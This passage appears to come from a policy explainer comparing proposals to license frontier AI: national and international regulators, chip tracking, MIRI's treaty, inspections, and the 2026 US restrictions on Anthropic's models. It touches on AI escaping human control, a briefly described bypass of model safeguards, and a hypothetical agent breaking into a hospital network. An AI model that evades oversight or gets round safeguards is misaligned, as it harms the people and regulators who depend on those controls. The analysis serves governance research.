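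Companies would get their licences from national regulators. Trager and colleagues outline one licence for developing and deploying large models, one for the firms that train them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed firm. Small states could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them, which would save them the cost of building their own technical agency.

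The suggested threshold for a model licence is 10^24 operations, though it would need updating. This is quite low, since the laptop-sized Llama 3 8B falls only a little below it and a slightly larger model of the same kind would have needed a licence. The regulator would also require measures against unauthorised copying of the weights and forbidden kinds of fine-tuning. Nobody can enforce those measures once the weights are published, so developers could probably not publish a licensed model's weights at all unless the agreed standards made an exception.

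### Planes, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration, however, can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it decides that the country falls short. China and the European Union have similar policies, so a country that wants access to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

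The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Foreign ports may detain ships from a country that fails its audit, or refuse to let them in. Even ships from a compliant country may face expensive inspections after visiting a non-compliant port. This gives shipowners a reason to complain to a government that neglects its duties.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, looks more closely at whether the rules work. A country can pass all the right laws and still do badly, because assessors also judge it on 11 practical outcomes. The task force puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists.

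These systems do seem to change how states behave. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. But officials can stop a plane when it lands or a ship when it enters a port, while a model can cross a border as a download, and a product made with its help may look exactly like any other.

### One company in an uncertified state

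Suppose a company called Heron wants to train a model for industrial design in a country that has no AI regulator. Training will take 5 × 10^24 operations, or about ten weeks on 2,000 good chips. Heron needs no licence at home, but certified states won't sell it the chips. It tries to rent some abroad, but the data centres refuse because Heron has no licence as a firm.

Heron could move to a certified country and apply for a licence there, which would suit the scheme's designers. Suppose it stays instead, buys older chips from a dealer and finishes the model a year late. It cannot sell access to the model in certified countries, and a local manufacturer that used the model to design a pump cannot sell the pump there either. By this point, Heron and other companies are probably asking the government to join the scheme.

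The government passes the required laws and asks the international organization to monitor Heron on its behalf. After an audit, the country gets its certificate. Heron applies for a licence as a firm, hands over details of its training data and computing hardware, and submits the model for evaluation. If the model passes, Heron and the pump manufacturer can both sell abroad.

The import ban would be hard to enforce on a product like the pump, because a customs officer cannot tell which software someone used to design it and would have to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork. Trager and colleagues point to the systems that trace certified timber from forest to shop, but admit that controls on software would have to develop further. The ban would be easier to enforce against a large hosted service, which has a name, customers and bills.

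The scheme has even less hold over Heron if Heron gives the model's weights away. Honest companies in certified countries would avoid the model because they could lose their markets by building on it, but a ransomware gang would download it anyway. The trade penalties would still hurt Heron if it had other products to sell. An uncertified country with a large home market and its own chip industry could withstand the penalties much longer than Heron's country could.

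### Why the scheme leaves out armies

Trager and colleagues left out military AI mainly because private companies led the field and arms control is slow. But they expected military competition to be fiercer than competition between companies, and thought states lagging behind might have the strongest reasons to take less care over safety. They hoped people would come to expect military systems to meet at least civilian standards.

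Like the aviation and shipping systems they copied, the licensing proposals leave out the military. The main aviation treaty excludes military aircraft, and the main treaty on safety at sea exempts warships. These exemptions work tolerably well because an air force can't easily turn an unsafe airliner into a weapon that threatens other countries. An AI model that a civilian regulator had refused to license could be much more useful to a defence ministry.

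### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has one version for the United States and another for any country. Both would turn the government institutes that test AI into independent regulators and give them three licences to issue:

- **Training:** developers would need one for any model above 10^25 operations, and would have to show how they would manage its risks and shut it down if necessary.
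- **Compute:** cloud companies and data centres would need one above 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
- **Application:** a business building a product on a licensed model would need one too, with automatic approval if the product added no significant new ability.

The compute licence would cover much smaller facilities than the earlier proposals would. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10^17 operations a second, and at that speed a training run of 10^25 operations would take more than three years. A low threshold makes it harder to split one run between several small sites, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

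Some bans would apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses people at general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. To build a model, they would also need a strong argument that it won't use its dangerous abilities. A strict regulator might apply the ban on AI improving AI to ordinary research, such as Kyle O'Brien's experiments with AI agents.

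The regulator could withdraw a licence, and an expert board could order a model to be shut down. In the international version, ControlAI would also let the regulator delete a developer's systems and pursue criminal charges. Neither version mentions open-weight models, but the conditions would be hard to apply to them. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and someone who downloads a model could build a product without applying for an application licence.

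### Would the largest companies control the licences?

Critics of licensing have long worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped start the argument in May 2023 by asking the US Senate for a licensing regime. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* replied that the proposal wasn't "ready for prime time".

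Licences can protect large companies even if nobody intends that, because the cost of applying is roughly the same for everyone. Suppose an application costs $2 million in staff time, tests and lawyers. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The effect then depends heavily on where the threshold is:

| Size of training run | Approximate computing cost | Cost of the licence as a share of that |
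|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (Trager and colleagues' example) | $1.4 million | 140% |
| 10^25 (ControlAI's threshold) | $14 million | 14% |
| 10^27 (roughly a leading run in 2026) | $1.4 billion | 0.14% |

A licence required at 10^24 FLOP of training compute could drive out small developers while barely affecting the leading ones. This objection is much weaker at 10^26 or above, since anyone who can afford the training can afford the application. However, a high compute threshold would miss small but dangerous models.

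Capture can also happen after the rules are in place. ControlAI suggests that the American regulator fund itself with fees from the companies it oversees, as the Food and Drug Administration does. This would avoid some budget fights in Congress, but a regulator that depends on fees from five or six large companies may not want to close one of them. Fixed fees that don't depend on approvals would help. ControlAI would also have the Senate confirm the commissioners and limit how many could come from one party. These measures protect more against partisan control than against industry influence.

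Expertise is harder to separate from industry, because most people who know how to test these models work for the companies that build them. Trager and colleagues call capture an "ever-present concern" and suggest copying the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else.

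Even an experienced regulator can approve an unsafe product. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people within five months. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Foreign regulators could act before the FAA because each country can refuse an aircraft it doesn't trust. An AI licence would need to give countries the same freedom, so that one captured regulator could not approve a hosted model for the whole world, although refusals would do little to restrict models whose weights are published.

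### Belfield's inspectors and chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes giving an international body more direct access to companies. National regulators would still come first, requiring notice and a risk assessment before the largest training runs, and later adding security rules and audits of data centres. Eventually they would operate a "release gate", where they could stop a company from deploying a high-risk model until it had done more tests or added safeguards.

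An International AI Agency would then align the national rules and monitor whether companies and states followed them. It might eventually send inspectors into the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors could check only a few randomly chosen chips for tampering. The agency would also help poorer countries get access to advanced AI, which would give them a reason to join.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would penalise states that stayed out of the licensing system. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that already had plenty of chips would still be affected after a few years, as its stock became outdated. Belfield thinks six companies could supply enough information to start a register of the chips.

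Belfield's proposal, like jurisdictional certification, relies on national regulators, and Trager and colleagues also suggest withholding chips. Belfield's inspectors would look at companies and data centres, while auditors under jurisdictional certification would mainly look at governments. Withholding chips is easier to enforce than a ban on pumps, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. It would stop working if developers found ways to train powerful models with far fewer chips, or with chips scattered across many sites.

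Belfield thinks the agency would probably have to begin with American allies and without China. In that case, it would have no authority over Moonshot or Z.ai.

| Proposal | Who issues the licence | Who can take it away | What happens to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 memo | One US agency | Not specified, though acting without a licence could be a crime | Stricter review than for hosted access, before first publication |
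| Trager and colleagues | National regulators in certified states | The national regulator; the international body can refuse to certify the state | Probably no publication above the threshold without an exception |
| ControlAI | A national regulator | The regulator, while an expert board can order a shutdown | Not mentioned, but hard to reconcile with the duty to have a shutdown plan |
| Belfield | National regulators, through approval of training and release | The national regulator; other states can stop selling chips to the country | No separate rule; a regulator could refuse release |

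### Permission by letter

No government has adopted any of these schemes, but the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 worked somewhat like a licence. Officials decided who could use the two models and later widened the group. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

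Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the June order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular action needs a licence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* described these "is informed" letters two years before the order, which seems to have been much the same thing.

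Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and Anthropic's own statement give the sequence:

- **12 June:** the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and Anthropic switched both models off.
- **26 June:** Anthropic said that the government would let a group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models.
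- **1 July:** Fable 5 was back in public use, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more organisations, including foreign ones.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described, only verbally, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said it had found the same level of ability in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known things it didn't share. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was, because no one published the evidence.

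In this case, the weakness of the tests caused the opposite of the problem raised in the memo. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly, but Anthropic doubts that any developer can stop every narrow method. If one narrow method were enough reason to withdraw a model, hardly any model could keep a licence. A workable standard would have to account for how much extra harm the method allows and how easily people could do the same thing with another model.

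The process was also open to influence from other companies. The order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Amazon develops competing models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, so it is hard to tell whether the order served Amazon's interests. A regulator should accept warnings from competitors, who are often well placed to find faults, but it should also show the accused company the evidence and let it reply.

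Nationality was a poor way to decide who was dangerous. The order's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using the models but not a British safety tester. The EU was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Under jurisdictional certification, the United States could have kept sharing the model with certified allies while it investigated.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump has created the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Anthropic has faced restrictions, and in late June OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

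In the same statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government can reasonably answer that a full hearing might take months while attackers use the model. A licensing law could address both concerns by letting the regulator suspend a hosted model immediately for up to 14 days, provided that it gave written reasons within two days and heard the company's reply before the suspension ended. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under such a law the Commerce Department would have had to justify them or let them lapse.

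## Could a licence be verified, and would rival states accept it?

Under an international licence, China and the United States would each want to check that the other was refusing the training runs it had promised to refuse. Undeclared runs would be the hardest to find, especially inside military bases.

### A plan from people who want a ban

The most detailed plan for such checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that would rather stop the strongest systems than license them. MIRI is mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It thinks a superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis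 and colleagues drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
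| Further training, above 10^23, of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the treaty in effect requires an unusually strict licence. A French laboratory planning a run of 5 × 10^22 would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only approved techniques. An American or a Chinese inspector could refuse permission, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine.

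Scher and colleagues would ban training runs starting at the level of computation where Trager and colleagues would start requiring a licence. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that amount, and a leading model of 2026 takes roughly a thousand times that amount. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. Most supporters of a licence would allow far larger runs but would need many of the same methods to check them.

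### Counting the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any existing group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be kept in a declared data centre. The owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely.

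The draft gives countries 120 days to register all such groups. An appendix sets out a slower and probably more realistic timetable, which puts the largest sites under monitoring on the first day and the smallest within two years. Officials would search for chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slow cables between them would allow ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could repeat some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Security features inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect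 that versions that could resist a government will take another two to five years to develop.

The number of chips that a cheat can hide determines what they can train. This table gives MIRI's estimates for a run of 10^24 operations and scales them up to 10^27, roughly a leading run in 2026:

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | How hard the site is to find |
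|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |

A licence that applied only to the leading models would be much easier to verify than MIRI's ban. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could break the ban in 12 days, but could not train a model on the scale of the leading ones in any useful time.

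This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, a model that now takes 10^27 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^25, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in six weeks. If the trend lasted ten years, which is far from certain, 16 chips could train it in 12 days.

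### Forbidding research

MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, and would restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread one training run across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

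Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of the important ones. Governments would find it much harder to notice three people developing a new approach on ordinary computers. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing prohibited research, which would severely restrict universities. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

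A licensing system could instead lower its threshold every year, without banning any research. But officials would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

MIRI's researchers thought their plan would work technically if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that new methods could undermine it. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. That assumption looks weaker now that agents run experiments for researchers such as Kyle O'Brien. If models can advance research, inspectors have to monitor how people use them as well as look for new training.

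Scher and colleagues are even less optimistic about politics. They say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead, expose secrets and give governments powers they might abuse. Its penalties would also deter many states, since they start with sanctions but could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres, even in countries that had never joined. A country that left would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips. A licence could rely on milder penalties, such as the trade restrictions in jurisdictional certification.

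### Models that are already public

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of them were open. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these. Their limit of 10^23 operations on further training is meant only to prevent large improvements.

Inspection would not prevent small harmful changes to a model. By the usual estimate, repeating the biology fine-tuning from *Deep Ignorance* on a model with 2 trillion weights would take at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations, well below the threshold for reporting to inspectors.

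Open weights also give a secret project a head start. A government could train K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would pass MIRI's limit in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a project that had to train an equally good model from scratch.

The rules on chips would do more to restrict heavy use of the largest open models. Anyone running Kimi K3 on the 64 chips Moonshot recommends would have to use a monitored building. But a compressed copy would probably fit into the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s, so someone could run it slowly on unmonitored chips.

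### What the nuclear powers agreed to

People who want an international AI agency often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors mainly check civil nuclear plants in states without nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. They do not supervise the American or Chinese arsenals. An AI licence would have to bind the most powerful states, which the nuclear system largely leaves alone.

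Emery‑Xu and colleagues distinguish several arrangements that people often conflate when discussing a nuclear model. The one with the best historical record is non-proliferation with norms of use, in which a few powerful states keep the technology from spreading, agree on how to use it themselves and share some of the benefits with everyone else. This requires relatively little inspection, because tracking goods across borders is easier than monitoring what a rival does at home.

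Nuclear non-proliferation worked better than many people expected. According to Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent this, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Of McNamara's eight, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own.

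A similar club for AI might keep dangerous models from terrorists and small states, provided its members stopped publishing the weights. It would do much less about a race between the members. The superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals partly because each could already retaliate after any attack, so extra warheads added little. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether AI will reach a point where building a stronger system is no longer worth the risk.

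Verified restrictions, such as MIRI's treaty or any licence with real international checks, would bind the great powers too. Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it before the balance of power changed.

Under an international monopoly, a single body would control an input needed to build the strongest systems, such as advanced chips. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government report, proposed such a monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, after unanimously concluding that inspections alone could not provide security. Checking is simpler under a monopoly, since nobody else should have the equipment. But a state that captured the body would gain enormous power, and the 1946 plan failed.

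Verified restrictions have the weakest precedent. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. States agreed by treaty to give up biological weapons in the 1970s, but the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when these barely worked, and the United States withdrew from the agreement once they looked more promising.

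This is a serious warning, but there are few historical cases to learn from. MIRI can point to START I, the 1991 treaty under which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Rivals can evidently tolerate each other's inspectors. However, START I let both sides keep thousands of warheads, so neither had to give up its ability to retaliate.

A licence that let each country keep building AI under shared rules would be closer to START than MIRI's ban is. The comparison is less encouraging when a regulator has to refuse a model that an army badly wants. Whether a government would accept the refusal probably depends on what its leaders believe about the model. They would lose little by giving it up if they thought it would escape their control, but they would have a strong reason to cheat if they thought it would win a war.

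### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who earlier worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, reject the comparison altogether. They make three main arguments:

- **AI has far more uses.** The best-known use of splitting the atom is a weapon, while most uses of AI are commercial. Strict controls would therefore cost much more.
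- **Nothing in AI is as easy to control as enriched uranium.** Smugglers already move advanced chips, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips that developers need.
- **A small advantage in AI matters less.** Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Kahn and Horowitz would rely on existing regulators and standards bodies instead, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is compatible with some kinds of licence, since jurisdictional certification is modelled on that same organisation. Their argument is strong against trying to stop AI from spreading in general, but weaker against licensing a few enormous training runs. They also concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, although they call the idea unproven.

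The argument about chips is harder to answer. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) offers perhaps the best reply, which is to put inspectors inside the companies as well. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside the staff of each other's leading developers, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Because they could see what a team is working on, they would have less need to infer it from electricity use.

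This approach, which Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, needs no new technology. Companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI to search them. Whole-lab inspection could support a much more precise licence than a compute threshold. For example, a regulator could allow a company to train a medical model but stop it from using AI agents to design its next general model.

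Verification would let each country's spies into the other's best laboratories. Choussat and Khoja answer that AI companies leak secrets anyway, and that a government can steal most of what it wants. That may be true of many individual secrets, but seeing everything as it happens would be much more useful to a rival than stealing some of it. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It adds that the United States, which has many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them itself. It thinks a durable system may emerge only in a crisis.

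### The hardest case

Whole-lab inspection works for laboratories that inspectors know about. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden ones by comparing the number of chips manufacturers had sold with the number countries had declared. Suppose a country has bought 2 million chips and the records account for 98% of them. The other 40,000 might be broken, lost or in a bunker, where they could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about ten months.

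Smuggling makes the count less certain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A large building full of chips is still hard to hide from satellites, but an army has many large buildings that use a lot of power, and it has a plausible reason to keep foreigners out of them.

Inspectors who found the building would still have to work out what the chips inside were for. Armies use powerful computers for weather forecasts, weapons design and code-breaking, and would not want a rival to see any of this work. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring. This makes the treaty easier for a defence ministry to accept, but weakens the checks at the sites that other states have most reason to worry about.

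Some military systems would also lose their value if inspectors saw them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explain that a cyber weapon depends on secrecy, whereas explosives are just as dangerous after inspectors have counted them. An enemy that knows which flaw a cyber weapon exploits can repair it. A state could therefore have a genuine military reason to refuse an inspection, and its rival could not tell whether it was cheating.

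Under MIRI's draft, one country could demand to see a suspected site in another within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the treaty's council would have to agree to the inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, would let a council of 15 states approve inspections by majority vote. This would find more cheating, but the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, would be less likely to sign.

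Whistleblowers may be the best remaining source of information, since a programme with 40,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. A government with a good security service could still keep such a programme secret for a year or two. States would probably have to accept a licence that only made military cheating slow and risky, because no existing method could prevent it entirely.

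### What governments agreed in 2026

On 24 September 2026 President Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. The summit launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

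None of this resembles a licence, but the channel could be valuable if, say, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network and officials needed to explain that it wasn't an attack. MIRI's researchers outline six stages that might lead to their treaty. The second includes secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Such notice would be a natural first step towards a licence, but the summit does not appear to have produced any promise of it.

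In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is now based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help more countries benefit from AI. The organization does not appear to have any power to license developers or inspect data centres.

Some heads of AI companies have asked for more than governments have offered. Kahn and Horowitz note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guide for an international institution, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on that scale. OpenAI's 2023 proposal comes closest to a licence, because the agency could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their release. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies made the more modest request that the US government support international work on the tools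 needed to deliberately slow AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

In the newest proposal, made on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

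The independent checks could become part of a licence if governments also agreed on what should happen when a model failed one. Britain has not proposed blocking the release of a model that fails a check. The G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, works by consensus, as do the weapons talks in Geneva.

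## How have these proposals fared against other ways of governing AI?

No government had adopted a full licensing system for advanced AI by December 2026, but several had adopted parts of the idea, most often testing before release. American officials prefer to keep that testing voluntary. The heads of several leading AI companies want binding rules, and at least one wants the government to be able to block a model. Restrictions on publishing model weights have faced the most organised opposition. Plans for international enforcement have mostly been ignored.

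### Voluntary review

Under voluntary review, a company shows officials a new model before release and can release it whatever the officials conclude. The United States has used this system since President Trump's June 2026 order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

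The leading companies have accepted this arrangement while asking for more. On 29 September they signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the accord advocated similar steps. The government therefore adopted part of his plan but did not make it compulsory.

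Critics on the left and the right object to the secrecy of the American review. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had previewed it for selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this helps the biggest companies, which can prepare for a review whose rules their competitors have not seen.

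Officials could reasonably keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That risk doesn't justify hiding which models need a review, how long the review takes or how a company can dispute the result.

### Mandatory tests without a licence

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making the tests compulsory. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI, the US government's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

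Suppose the leading companies finish 30 models a year that need testing, and CAISI has the staff to test 20 of them on time. A licensing authority would make the other ten wait, while OpenAI's plan would let companies release them without a finished test. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and would first give CAISI more money, staff and secure computers.

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws once a federal system covering the same risks is in place. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary with the same title as OpenAI's document, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the override could come too early. Congress could pass it quickly, but agreed tests for some of these risks, such as loss of control, do not exist yet. California's law, which is already in force, could therefore be overridden years before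 its replacement was ready.

OpenAI's plan also fits open-weight models poorly. CAISI would assess the risk of the "deployed system", including its safeguards, but users can remove those safeguards when the weights are published.

Anthropic went further eight days later. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* accompanied a framework modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This is close to a licensing system. The main difference is that a developer could release a model if the regulator did nothing, whereas under licensing it would have to wait for approval. This matters most for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

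By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

### The bill that Anthropic had to revise

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives its main terms:

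- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.
- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.
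- Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Magpie, the imaginary model that finds and exploits software flaws, would be hard to block under this standard. Suppose 12,500 organisations still run the vulnerable web server and an attack would cost each of them $100,000. Officials would have to show that attackers were likely to hit more than 10,000 of them soon. The developer could plausibly answer that the attackers would hit far fewer.

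Safety advocates reacted angrily to the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The Commerce Department's June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helps explain this worry, since the department did not have to meet a threshold like the bill's when it sent the letter.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of its newer ideas about slowing development were not yet ready to become legal text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept. This seems fair, because a legislator who wants a quick deal has little reason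 to ask for more than the industry offers. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### What Congress did with the idea

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

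These tiers set duties by company size, unlike the tiers that advocates of release rules want. This spares startups, but a small company with one very dangerous model might face lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one. Congress could fix this by adding a capability threshold.

An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Those powers are closer to a licensing authority's.

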